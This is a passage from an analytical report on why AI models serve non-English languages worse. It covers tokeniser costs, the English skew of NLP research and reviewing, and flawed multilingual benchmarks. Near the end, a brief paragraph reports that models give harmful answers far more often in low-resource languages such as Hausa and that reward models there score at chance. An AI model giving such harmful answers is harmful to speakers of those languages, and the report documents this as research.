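If the list has room for only three new pieces, the process stops before it adds any from Swahili. *The* and *then* are now one token each and *hen* is two, while *watu* is still four tokens and *mtu* three. The average number of tokens per word, called fertility, is about 1.2 for English and 3.5 for Swahili.

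The cause here is competition for places on the list. If the same Swahili words had their own tokeniser, also with room for three new pieces, it could add *tu*, *mtu* and *wa*. *Mtu* would then be one token and *watu* two, for a fertility of 1.5.

The problem is worse for scripts that need several bytes per character, because the tokenisers of most large models start from bytes rather than letters. A tokeniser must join bytes twice to turn a Devanagari letter into a single token. If it does not, the model receives fragments of letters, which correspond to no sound or meaning. As Shani and colleagues point out, the model can then treat two unrelated characters as similar just because they share a byte.

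The effect persists in current models, whose vocabularies are far larger than the one in this example. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026), a study by the Swedish company Klang, gives the example of *meeting*, which is a single token for GPT-6.1, a model with a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries. The Swedish translation, *mötet*, is split into two tokens, *mö* and *tet*. Silfverström sent the same 3,000 sentences through twelve of the newest models from nine companies and counted the tokens billed. Every model used between 32% and 68% more tokens for Swedish than for English, and Finnish took up to twice as many. Swedish is related to English, is written in Latin letters, has plenty of text on the web and is the language of a wealthy country, so few other languages are likely to need fewer extra tokens.

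The shared vocabulary explains only part of the difference. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, a 2025 study, trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each on a single language, so no language had to compete with English for places in the vocabulary. Even with the same vocabulary size and the same amount and kind of data, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content. Choosing the best vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences, as did letting tokens run across the spaces between words. Simply enlarging all vocabularies did not help. So something about the languages or their scripts makes the usual method work less well for them, but this is far from showing that a model would find them harder to learn.

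### How token counts have changed

*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 tokenisers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The table gives the number of tokens per character in each language, relative to English.

| Tokeniser (vocabulary size) | Spanish | Vietnamese | Turkish | Arabic | Hindi | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (50,000) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
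| Llama 2 (32,000) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (128,000) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 (256,000) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The penalty for Hindi fell by about two-thirds between GPT-2's tokeniser, from 2019, and the two tokenisers from 2024. A larger vocabulary helps, but Llama 2's tokeniser has a smaller vocabulary than GPT-2's and still has a lower penalty for all of these languages. The Chinese and Korean figures overstate the disadvantage to users, because a character in those scripts carries more content than a Latin letter.

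Chiu's figures for Russian are best ignored. They put GPT-2's token rate for Russian at 14.9 times its rate for English, but the ratio can't be much above 10, because a Cyrillic letter is two bytes and so takes at most two tokens, while English needs roughly one token for every four or five letters. The Russian sample was probably larger than the English one.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can be misleading too. GPT-2 uses 91 tokens per "word" of Japanese, but Japanese is written without spaces between words, so the software counted whole phrases as words. Comparing token counts for translations of the same text avoids this problem. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) did this for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenisers released in 2023 and 2024. Amharic took up to 10 times as many tokens as English on the older tokenisers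 and 6.8 times as many on the newest commercial one. Indigenous languages of South America took between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many tokens as English.

Camara also built a vocabulary from Portuguese text, with no Guarani or Quechua in it. It needed fewer tokens than any of the global tokenisers for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of poorer countries, and about 24% fewer for Guarani and Quechua. Camara is promoting a system of his own, but the measurement code and data are public.

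### What the extra tokens cost

CLEAR, a research coalition that studies how fairly AI treats different languages, cites a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam (a language of southern India) and 78 in Amharic. Companies that charge by the token would charge twice as much for the Malayalam version as for the English, and six times as much for the Amharic. *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the coalition found token use differed by up to 17 times across 200 languages within a single model.

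The number of speakers did not fully explain the differences. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, did well despite being absent from the coalition's Common Crawl figures. It did so because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the data covers.

Answers that take more tokens also arrive more slowly, since a model produces them one token at a time. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counts this delay, along with higher prices and lost context, as a penalty that speakers face before the model does any work.

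A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. At six Amharic tokens for every English one, a window that holds 60 pages of English holds 10 pages of Amharic. A co-founder of Activate AI, an Indian investment fund, told reporters that this matters for teaching, because a good tutor has to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes. In a language that uses more tokens, those mistakes drop out of the window sooner.

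Training also suffers if developers allot data to each language by token count. Suppose they allot one billion tokens each to English and Telugu and use the Llama 3 tokeniser, which produces 1.4 tokens per English word and ten per Telugu word. The model would read about 700 million English words and 100 million Telugu words. A Telugu word carries more content than an English one, but not seven times as much. If developers already train on all the Telugu text they can find, however, cutting it into more tokens does not reduce the amount the model sees.

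*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much higher cost. It assumes that the computing a model needs grows with the square of the length of its input, so a language with twice as many tokens would cost four times as much to train on. A training run that costs $105 million in English would cost $420 million in that language. The estimate is probably too high, because developers normally cut training text into stretches of fixed length. Twice as many tokens then means twice as many stretches, and roughly twice the cost.

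### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

Lundin and colleagues also tested whether languages with high fertility get worse answers. They ran eleven models on AfriMMLU, IrokoBench's multiple-choice knowledge questions on five subjects: elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 30 points lower in the African languages than in English. For each of the ten models with a public tokeniser, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility in each subject, which gave 50 lines.

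All 50 lines sloped downwards, so accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. The steepest line was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where accuracy was lower by 18.5 points for each extra token per word. On that line, a language with 1.5 tokens per word would score about 68% and one with 3 tokens about 40%. The flattest line, for DeepSeek R1 on global facts, was practically level.

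Tested separately, 24 of the 50 lines were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce two or three. Twelve remained significant after a correction for running so many tests, and ten of those belonged to the four smallest models. These figures do not fully support the claim in Lundin and colleagues' workshop abstract that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy". The 50 lines also share the same few languages, so they are not independent evidence.

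The fertility figures are open to doubt. Lundin and colleagues place Amharic in the middle of their range, below Swahili at 2.8 tokens per word. But Camara found that Amharic needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English for the same text. Amharic probably also uses fewer words than English, which implies far more than 2.8 tokens per word.

The larger difficulty, as with Telugu in Llama 3, is that high fertility and scarce text occur together. Either could produce the downward lines, so Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

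TokLens has the same problem with different data. Chiu found no significant link between the quality of a tokeniser and its model's scores on English tests after correcting for the number of comparisons. But on MMLU-ProX, the exam in 29 languages, he found a strong link, with models scoring higher in languages where the tokeniser kept a larger share of words whole.

He then looked at Qwen2.5, a family of models of different sizes that share one tokeniser. Enlarging the model helped most in the languages whose words the tokeniser kept whole, with a correlation of 0.91. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it doesn't vary the tokeniser. The comparison is again between languages, and those with the most whole-word tokens probably also have the most training text. He acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

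Comparing models with similar tokenisers is more informative. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its V3 model, with essentially the same vocabulary. In Lundin and colleagues' results, V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, while the gap for R1 was 23 points. Further training and longer reasoning could therefore close about a third of V3's gap without better tokenisation.

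Hindi is a second case. The tokenisers of Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Qwen3 family are almost equally wasteful there, using 4.2 and 3.9 times as many tokens per character as in English. Yet on MMLU-ProX, Phi-4 scored far lower in Hindi than in English, while the largest Qwen3 model scored almost as high in Hindi as in English. The Qwen model is many times bigger and had more time to reason, so the comparison does not isolate any one cause. But it shows that a model can do well in a language its tokeniser cuts up badly. The extra tokens still make the model slower and more expensive to use.

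### Fairer tokenisers, and models that read bytes

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change only the tokeniser. Chiu, and Lundin and colleagues, both cite Ali and colleagues (2024), who trained models on European languages with different tokenisers. The choice made almost no difference to performance in English, but in the other languages an unsuitable tokeniser could lower performance and raise the cost of training by up to 68%. All the languages had plenty of text, so the result shows that tokenisers can do harm by themselves, but not how much of the performance gap in Hausa or Amharic they cause.

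At each step, parity-aware byte-pair encoding finds the language that the tokeniser currently serves worst and adds to the vocabulary the piece that helps that language most. In a simplified version run on the small corpus above, Swahili words start with an average of 3.5 tokens and English words with 3.3, so the method first adds the Swahili piece *tu*. English then has the higher average, so the method adds *he*, and then *mtu* for Swahili. After three steps, Swahili has a fertility of 2.0 and English 2.3, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 under ordinary byte-pair encoding.

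In this example, the fairer method raises the token count of the whole corpus from 36 to 52. With a realistic vocabulary the increase is much smaller. The last places in a list of 100,000 or more go to rare strings that save few tokens, so giving them to another language adds few tokens to English text. In its developers' tests, the method made token counts more equal with a negligible loss of compression overall and no substantial effect on how well the models performed. More equal counts make charges fairer for users who pay by the token, but the lack of a substantial effect on performance counts against the idea that uneven token counts are a main cause of wrong answers.

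MYTE, a 2024 method, replaces UTF-8 itself. It collects the common word parts of each language and gives them short codes, so a common Hindi ending need not take more bytes than a common English one. The MYTE paper reports that this shortened the text in all 99 languages examined, most of all in non-European languages and non-Latin scripts. Models using it also predicted text better, and the difference in prediction between languages narrowed. This is some of the best evidence that part of the gap comes from encoding. However, the method needs a reasonable list of words for each language to collect the word parts, and the languages with the least text may not have one.

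MAGNET, from the same year, is a model that reads bytes and has a small component that sets where one segment ends and the next begins. Earlier systems of this kind used a single component for all languages and still cut non-Latin scripts too finely. MAGNET has a separate component for each script, and its developers can set how long the segments should be, so that a sentence has a similar number of them in Telugu and English. The developers report more even segments, faster processing and better results on some tasks. However, the model is more complicated, and they have to decide in advance which scripts it will support.

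A simpler option is to have no vocabulary and let the model read every byte or character. Languages then no longer compete for places in the vocabulary, and Shani and colleagues report that such models narrow the gaps between languages. But an English token covers four or five letters on average, so even English would take four or five times as many steps, with a corresponding rise in computation. Some languages also still need more bytes than others for the same content. A Hindi word that takes 15 bytes takes 15 steps, three times as many as its English equivalent.

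Developers could instead keep ordinary tokens and enlarge the vocabulary, as many have done since 2019. Each added entry needs more parameters. In a model that represents every token by 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 256,000 entries uses about a billion parameters. That is a small fraction of a large commercial model but an eighth of a model with 8 billion parameters, which people can run without an internet connection. A large vocabulary also doesn't guarantee good answers. BLOOM, an openly multilingual model with 251,000 entries, averaged 3.8 on the English tests that Chiu used, while a Llama 2 model of similar size with 32,000 entries averaged 8.8.

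Most of these remedies have to come before pretraining, because a model learns a meaning for each token and its vocabulary is hard to change afterwards. This matters most to developers outside the United States and China. Camara points out that they usually start from one of a few existing models and train it further in their own language. Further training can teach such a model more Amharic, but it normally leaves the original vocabulary in place, so users would still pay for the extra tokens.

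## Is too little research done on languages other than English?

Most researchers in natural language processing work on English. According to one explanation of the language gap, this is why their methods suit English and developers rarely learn what a system for Hausa or Telugu would need. Paper counts show fairly clearly that there is little research on other languages, but it is much harder to show that this makes the systems for those languages worse.

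### Papers by language

The newest count comes from *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer review. It sorted 7,906 papers from the field's main conferences between 2023 and 2025 by the languages studied.

| What the paper studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 77.8% |
| Several named languages | 903 | 11.4% |
| One language other than English | 350 | 4.4% |
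| Many languages, without a full list or any names | 333 | 4.2% |
| No natural language, only symbols or mathematics | 168 | 2.1% |

Half of the 350 papers on a single language other than English were about Chinese. There were 27 on Arabic, 18 on German, 16 on Korean, 11 on Bengali and 6 on Greek. The half not about Chinese made up about 2% of all the papers counted.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the papers using their titles, abstracts and reviews. It matched human labels exactly on 93 of 100 test papers. Its mistakes leaned towards English, and it labelled both of the test papers that involved no natural language as English, so 77.8% may be slightly too high.

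A broader sample gives a lower figure. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, drew 431 random papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They classified 204 of them (47%) as studying English and 58 as studying Chinese, the next most common language. The archive goes back decades and includes papers from workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main conferences. According to *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), most papers that name a language appear in workshops, for large languages as well as small ones. The two counts also treat doubtful cases differently, and such cases are common. Gagnier and Kirubakaran first labelled the papers separately, and they agreed on the exact set of languages only 73% of the time.

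The share of papers that test only on English varies widely between subfields. *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) classified the 461 papers given as talks at ACL's 2021 conference and found that 69.4% tested their methods on English alone. No paper in the section on translation and multilingual methods did so, and without that section the share rises to about 79%. It was 90.5% for dialogue systems, the forerunners of today's chatbots, and 100% for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is favourable. Among papers presenting new datasets and tests, 77.1% used only English. The 2021 figures and the newer ones come from different methods, so comparing them can't reveal a small change, but they show no sign of a large shift away from English.

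For the longer history, Joshi and colleagues went through eleven conferences, journals and workshop series, mostly from 1990 on, and measured how evenly the papers spread their attention. If *s* is a language's share of all the language mentions at a conference, the measure is

entropy = −(the sum of *s* × ln *s* over all languages)

A conference that mentions only English has an entropy of 0. If 90% of mentions are of English and 1% are of each of ten other languages, the entropy is 0.56, and an equal split among the same eleven languages gives 2.4. Entropy rose markedly in the 2010s at several large conferences, which Joshi and colleagues tentatively attribute to growing interest in methods that work across languages.

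They also ranked languages by the number of papers mentioning them and computed a typical rank for each of their six resource classes, using a harmonic mean. This gives most weight to the highest-ranked languages in a class, so two languages ranked 2nd and 200th would average about 4th.

| Class | ACL | EMNLP | LREC | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most resources) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
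| 3 | 63 | 67 | 45 | 59 |
| 2 | 157 | 172 | 104 | 133 |
| 1 | 372 | 367 | 261 | 293 |
| 0 (fewest resources) | 725 | 698 | 811 | 667 |

LREC is a conference that specialises in datasets and other language resources. It and the workshops covered languages in the middle classes more than ACL did, but languages in the bottom class hardly appeared even there.

Counting mentions of a language is a crude way to measure research on it. When *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) repeated this method, the search counted citations of an author called Serrano as mentions of the Serrano language, and the phrase "unlike English" as research on English.

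All these counts also miss work published elsewhere. Blasi and colleagues point out that the Japanese language-processing society published 396 papers at its 2020 conference alone. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023), a survey of papers written in English, treats its figures as a lower limit on linguistic diversity for the same reason. The omission probably matters much more for Japanese and Chinese than for Hausa. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), which gathered research on African languages from many publishers, found 1,902 papers, the earliest from about 2005. That number is growing fast but is still less than a third of the English-only papers that Barkhordar and colleagues counted in three years.

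### The Bender rule

In 2011 the linguist Emily Bender called on researchers to name the language they study, especially when it is English. The field now calls this the Bender rule. Gagnier and Kirubakaran cite a 2022 study by Ducel and colleagues, who found that only half of the ACL papers they examined followed it.

A paper that names no language is usually about English. Someone who builds a summariser for Finnish has to mention Finnish, but someone who builds one for English can just call it a summariser, because readers will assume English. This is why English is only the second most common language in paper titles, according to *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), although researchers study it far more than any other. Counts that rely on papers naming their language therefore understate the amount of research on English. Joshi and colleagues' count has this flaw. Barkhordar and colleagues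 reduced it by instructing Gemini to assume English when a paper named no language but used well-known English test sets.

Not naming English as the language studied also makes results sound more general than they are. A method tested only on English is described as a method for summarising text, and nothing prompts a reader to ask whether it would work in Turkish. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) examined 110 papers that claimed to cover structurally different languages, and even among these, four never said which languages they used. The rest used a median of 11, and English, German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than half. No language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

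### Citations and money

Blasi and colleagues tested whether papers that cover more languages are cited more. They counted the languages mentioned in each paper from the ACL Anthology and ranked its citations against those of papers from the same year and venue. They then fitted two statistical models of citations, only one of which included a general effect for the number of languages. The two models predicted citations equally well. Both let the effect vary by research area, so the result rules out a general citation advantage, but there could still be one in particular areas, such as translation.

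Covering more languages didn't reduce researchers' citations either. But testing a method in ten languages takes much more work than testing it in one, and on this evidence the extra work brings no more recognition.

Blasi and colleagues also tested how well a language's number of speakers and those speakers' estimated GDP predict the number of papers on it. They estimated GDP by giving each language a share of the national economy equal to its share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they counted as 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This method will overstate the wealth of minorities who are poorer than their neighbours.

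Many languages have no papers, so the statistical model had one part for whether a language has any papers and another for how many it has. The team tried GDP, number of speakers or neither in each part and scored how well each version predicted data not used to fit it. The table gives some of the scores relative to the best version's.

| Predictor of how many papers | Predictor of having any papers | Score relative to the best |
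|---|---|---|
| GDP | GDP | 0 |
| GDP | Speakers | −20.2 |
| Speakers | GDP | −31.9 |
| Speakers | Speakers | −69.8 |
| Neither | Neither | −437.1 |

GDP predicts the number of papers clearly better than the number of speakers does, since the gap of 69.8 is about five times its standard error. But the number of speakers alone gives more than four-fifths of the improvement that GDP gives over using neither predictor. The two predictors also overlap heavily, because this kind of GDP estimate is the number of speakers multiplied by the average income of their country. The comparison shows that income per head also matters, since between two languages with equal numbers of speakers, the one from the richer country tends to get more papers.

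### How reviewers treat papers on other languages

Before a conference accepts a paper, a few other researchers review it. Barkhordar and colleagues looked for language-of-study bias in these reviews, meaning that a reviewer judges a paper by the language it studies rather than by its merit. They compared each comment with the paper's claims. Asking for English experiments is unfair if a paper on Korean word-building makes no claims about other languages, but fair if its authors claim that their method works in any language.

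A comment counted as negative bias if the reviewer marked the work down for its language, or treated another language, often English, as the required standard. It counted as positive bias if the reviewer praised the choice of language without engaging with the research. One reviewer wrote, for example, "More work in low-resource languages is always good."

The team used AI models to pick out comments that might be biased, and added a varied set that the models had classified as harmless. At least three people with a strong background in the field then labelled each of the 534 comments, with access to the full paper and the other reviews. They set aside five that they could not judge. Of the remaining 529, they labelled 73 as negative bias, 17 as positive bias and 439 as unbiased. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

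The team then tested how well six AI models could reproduce these labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with an average F1 score of 87 out of 100 across the three labels, so they ran it on 15,645 reviews of the 7,906 papers.

| Papers on | Reviews | Reviews flagged | Share | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language other than English | 676 | 100 | 14.8% | 71 | 31 |
| Chinese only (included above) | 352 | 37 | 10.5% | 31 | 6 |
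| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% | 51 | 31 |
| Many languages, not fully listed | 595 | 2 | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
| English | 12,125 | 45 | 0.4% | 43 | 2 |

Reviews of papers on a single language other than English were about 40 times as likely to contain a flagged comment as reviews of English papers. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one, and by five to one for Chinese. A few reviews contained both kinds of bias. Papers on "multilingual" methods that didn't list the languages got almost no biased comments, perhaps because reviewers can't object to a language that isn't named. But Gemini was given only the title, abstract and review, so it may have missed languages named later in the paper.

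Barkhordar and colleagues found four patterns in the negative comments that people had labelled.

| Pattern | What the reviewer does | Share of negative comments |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for generality | Asks for tests in more languages, though the authors never claimed their results would carry over | 62% |
| Dismissal of impact | Accepts the work but says too few people will care, or that a new language is no real novelty | 16% |
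| Questioning the choice | Asks the authors to justify studying that language at all | 12% |
| English as the gold standard | Names English as the missing proof | 9% |

One reviewer asked why a paper on Sanskrit compound words covered only Sanskrit, since German forms compounds too. A reviewer would be unlikely to ask why a paper on English covered only English.

The 40-fold difference may come partly from how the study defined bias, so it doesn't establish that reviewers are 40 times as biased against other languages as against English. Gemini was told to treat any comment about other languages as fair if the paper had not clearly limited its claims to particular languages. An English paper that never names its language therefore can't trigger the most common label, however many reviewers ask for tests in Spanish. If only one in forty reviews of English papers concerned a paper that did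 limit its claims, and Gemini flagged those reviews at the 14.8% rate found for papers on other languages, the overall rate for English would be 0.4%, which is what the team found. The study doesn't report how many English papers limit their claims, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition. A better comparison would count how often reviewers of each kind of paper ask for tests in another language.

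The other weaknesses matter less. Gemini's labels differed from the human ones on 34 of the 529 comments, mostly because it missed bias, so the true rates could be higher. The figures for single languages are mostly unreliable. Bengali's 25%, for example, comes from six flagged reviews out of 24. The kind of paper can't explain much of the difference. Reviewers made more negative comments about dataset papers than about papers on new models, and papers on small languages are often about datasets, but the negative rate for dataset papers was only 2.2%, compared with 10.5% for papers on one language other than English.

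Most of the public reviews belong to accepted papers, so if biased reviews help get papers rejected, the worst cases are missing from the sample. The study also counts comments, not rejections, which limits what it can show about the language gap. The demand for extra languages could still discourage work on Bengali or Greek by making it harder to publish, but that is an inference.

### How scarce research could make systems worse

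When fewer researchers work on a language, it has fewer datasets, tools and benchmarks, and fewer trained people to build a system or notice its mistakes. The shortage also means researchers choose general methods by how well they work in English.

Ruder and colleagues collected examples of methods that suit English better than some other languages. The n-gram models that dominated the field for years predicted each word from the few before it. That works well in English but badly in languages with many rare word forms, such as Turkish. In languages with free word order, related words are also often too far apart for these models to connect. Researchers had an alternative that represented each word as a bundle of features, but they used it less. A later kind of neural network was worse at making verbs agree in Basque than in English, and a program for finding sentence structure without labelled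 examples was biased towards structures that branch the way English ones do.

Joshi and colleagues estimated how much of human language the field was overlooking. They used a database of the world's languages that records 192 features, such as the order of verb and object, with 1,139 possible values in total. They found that 549 of these values occur only in languages from the three classes with the fewest resources. They suggested that such features explain why a multilingual system from 2019 did badly at matching English sentences with their translations.

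| Language | Speakers | Values missing from better-resourced languages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300 million | 0 | 7.8% |
| Kabyle (Algeria) | 5.6 million | 8 | 39.1% |
| Swahili | 18 million | 8 | 45.6% |
| Amharic | 22 million | 9 | 60.7% |
| Breton (France) | 210,000 | 7 | 83.5% |

The comparison of Arabic with Amharic, which belongs to the same family, is suggestive. But of the four languages where the technology works poorly, Breton has the fewest unusual values and by far the highest error rate. A shortage of text explains Breton's error rate at least as well as neglected grammar does.

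Better evidence for the value of research comes from word inflection, the task of producing a form such as *runs* from *run* and a description of the form's grammar. Blasi and colleagues report that the UniMorph project brought together linguists who knew many languages, and that coverage and accuracy improved over several years, with tests in about 140 languages. The project was cheap, and contributors earned publications or shared authorship. But this task needs only a small set of carefully made examples, while translation and speech synthesis, which people actually use, need large amounts of data and computing, and so a great deal of money.

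Large collaborations don't necessarily give a language trained researchers either. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) count 9 papers with at least 15 authors in the ACL Anthology for 2020 and 135 for 2025. Many of these projects recruit speakers of neglected languages, and some present the work as a way into research. Yet people whose first paper was one of these almost never published in the archive again. Many of the papers are recent and their authors have had little time to write another, so the share who publish again will probably turn out somewhat higher.

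Ousidhoum and colleagues also examined the claims in 100 papers on multilingual methods or low-resource languages. About half gave reducing inequality or serving a community as a goal, but few showed how a new dataset or test would do either. Some justified a dataset mainly on the grounds that none existed, which doesn't mean that speakers need it or that anyone will build a product with it. A count of the papers on a language may therefore overstate how much the research helps its speakers.

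### Better models without more papers

The strongest objection is that leading models have improved a lot in languages that researchers hardly study. Only 11 of the 7,906 conference papers were about Bengali alone, yet Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Bengali as in English on Global-MMLU. OpenAI's models also improved greatly in Amharic between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and no surge of papers on Amharic explains that improvement.

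Joshi and colleagues predicted part of this in 2020. Older methods needed people to label examples in every language. Pretraining, they argued, would need only raw text in each language and labelled data in some. If so, scarce research matters less once a language has a fair amount of text on the web. But they expected pretraining to widen the gap for languages with almost no text, so the success in Bengali is little evidence of what will happen in Dagbani.

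Companies build the systems that most people use, and Blasi and colleagues accept that a count of papers leaves out proprietary technology. But companies also take part in published research. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), more than a third of papers in 2024 had an author from industry. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025) finds that patents tend to draw on papers about practical applications. Companies can therefore pick up useful general methods from conference papers, but a paper on Hausa may never affect a chatbot.

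Some research on other languages also contributed to the leading models' improvement. Much of the published work on multilingual pretraining, including the early experiments on adding languages to a model of fixed size, tested many languages at once. Companies also do unpublished work. OpenAI paid professional translators to put MMLU into other languages, and nobody outside the company knows how much similar effort went into training. The evidence suggests that not every language needs its own body of published research, but it doesn't show that research on English alone would have been enough.

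In safety, a lack of text may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of research. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 studies and report that the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Developers tune models using reward models, which are programs that score answers. In low-resource languages, these picked the better answer only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. Lucas and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining. If they are right, better tuning methods will do little until the underlying model has learned the language, which mostly takes text.

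Good language technology can also attract research, because researchers prefer languages that already have datasets, benchmarks and a model that works well enough to experiment with. The number of papers would therefore be correlated with the quality of systems even if the papers did nothing to improve them.

Research probably helps most where someone has to look closely at a language's data to see what is wrong, as Penedo and colleagues did with their mislabelled Dagbani corpus. Collecting more web pages would not have solved that problem.

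## Do skewed evaluations hide the gap, or help to cause it?

Critics of multilingual benchmarks claim that poor tests misstate the size of the language gap, and that missing tests help to cause it because developers neglect languages they cannot test. The evidence for the first claim is strong, though some faults in the tests exaggerate the gap and others conceal it. The second claim is plausible but much harder to prove.

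### Which languages have tests, and for what

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. An AI model extracted the details from the papers, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the datasets. Many other languages appear in only one, so the collection has no second test to check their results against. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share of such languages at 36%, but they also count 48 of them, which would be 22%, so the actual number is unclear. Only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages appear in the collection.

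Many of these languages have tests for only a few skills. The researchers sorted the tests into 15 kinds of task. The ten languages with the most resources had tests for a median of 14, while the 160 languages with the fewest usually had tests for one to three. In Joshi and colleagues' class 0, more than half of the testing was translation or simple classification, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and about 1% was on safety. The whole collection had only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, nearly all of them in better-resourced languages. For most small languages, a company could not use these benchmarks to find out whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

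An earlier review, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers far more tests in less detail. Wu and colleagues screened 370,000 papers and kept 2,024 studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that contain tests in languages other than English. English was still the most common language, even though they excluded English-only tests, because so many multilingual tests include it. In two-thirds of the studies, models only had to choose or label something, and in 23.5% they only had to write. Wu and colleagues also sorted 10,000 chatbot requests in each of six languages, and writing made up 30–45% of the requests in every language. These came from two research collections, so ordinary users' requests may differ. Still, a model can do well on most of these tests and write badly, so the tests probably hide part of the gap.

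The two reviews seem to disagree about translation. Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of the studies used untranslated text, while Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of their material was translated from English. The figures differ because Wu and colleagues counted each test once, however many languages it covered, while Uppadhyay and colleagues counted every language in a dataset separately, so a test translated into forty languages counts forty times. Anyone who wants comparable scores in many languages therefore depends mostly on translations, especially in the languages with the fewest resources.

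### Wrong questions and misread answers

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on it in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. Eight of the eleven models did worse in French than in Swahili, even though far more text exists in French.

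The Google researchers found two faults in the test. The program that read the models' answers was designed for English number formats. A French answer may give two thousand as 2.000, which the program read as 2. Fixing this alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. In Bengali, models often answered in Bengali digits, which the program did not recognise.

The other fault was in the translations. In one English problem, every second glass cost 60% of the full price, but in the German version each additional glass did, which gives a different total. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points to GPT-5's French score. The table shows how many points each model was below its own English score, before and after both corrections.

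| Model and language | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The gap almost vanished for the strongest models, even though none of the models had changed. But the smaller models' trouble with Swahili was mostly real.

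The corrected test may err a little the other way. The researchers looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini retranslate these questions, repeating this or rewording them until models could solve them. The method catches errors that make a question harder but misses harmless ones, such as a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday". It could also remove a correct translation that was difficult for models in that language. Where scores are close to 100%, the test also has little room to show a gap.

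Mistranslation and misread answers both exaggerate the gap. Mistranslation should exaggerate it most where translation is worst, and *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) points out that machine translation introduces more errors the fewer resources a language has.

### How Global-MMLU was built

Global-MMLU, the exam on which Anthropic reports its scores, began as an attempt to fix earlier translations of MMLU. ChatGPT had produced one of the most widely used. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) translated all of the roughly 14,000 English questions with Google Translate. They chose it over a chatbot partly because language models tend to favour their own wording, which could have given one of the tested models an advantage. People then improved the translations in some languages, and for ten others the team used professional translations that OpenAI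 had already published.

| Source of the translation | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, with corrections by paid professionals | 4 | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| OpenAI's professional translators | 10 | Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate, with some corrections by volunteers | 11 | Amharic, Telugu, Turkish |
| Google Translate alone | 16 | Hausa, Igbo, Somali |

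The professionals edited 38.5% of the translations on average and the volunteers 17.7%. The volunteers had less time and money, so their lower rate doesn't mean that their languages had better translations. A language needed only 50 questions corrected by people to join the volunteer group, so most of the Amharic test could be raw machine output.

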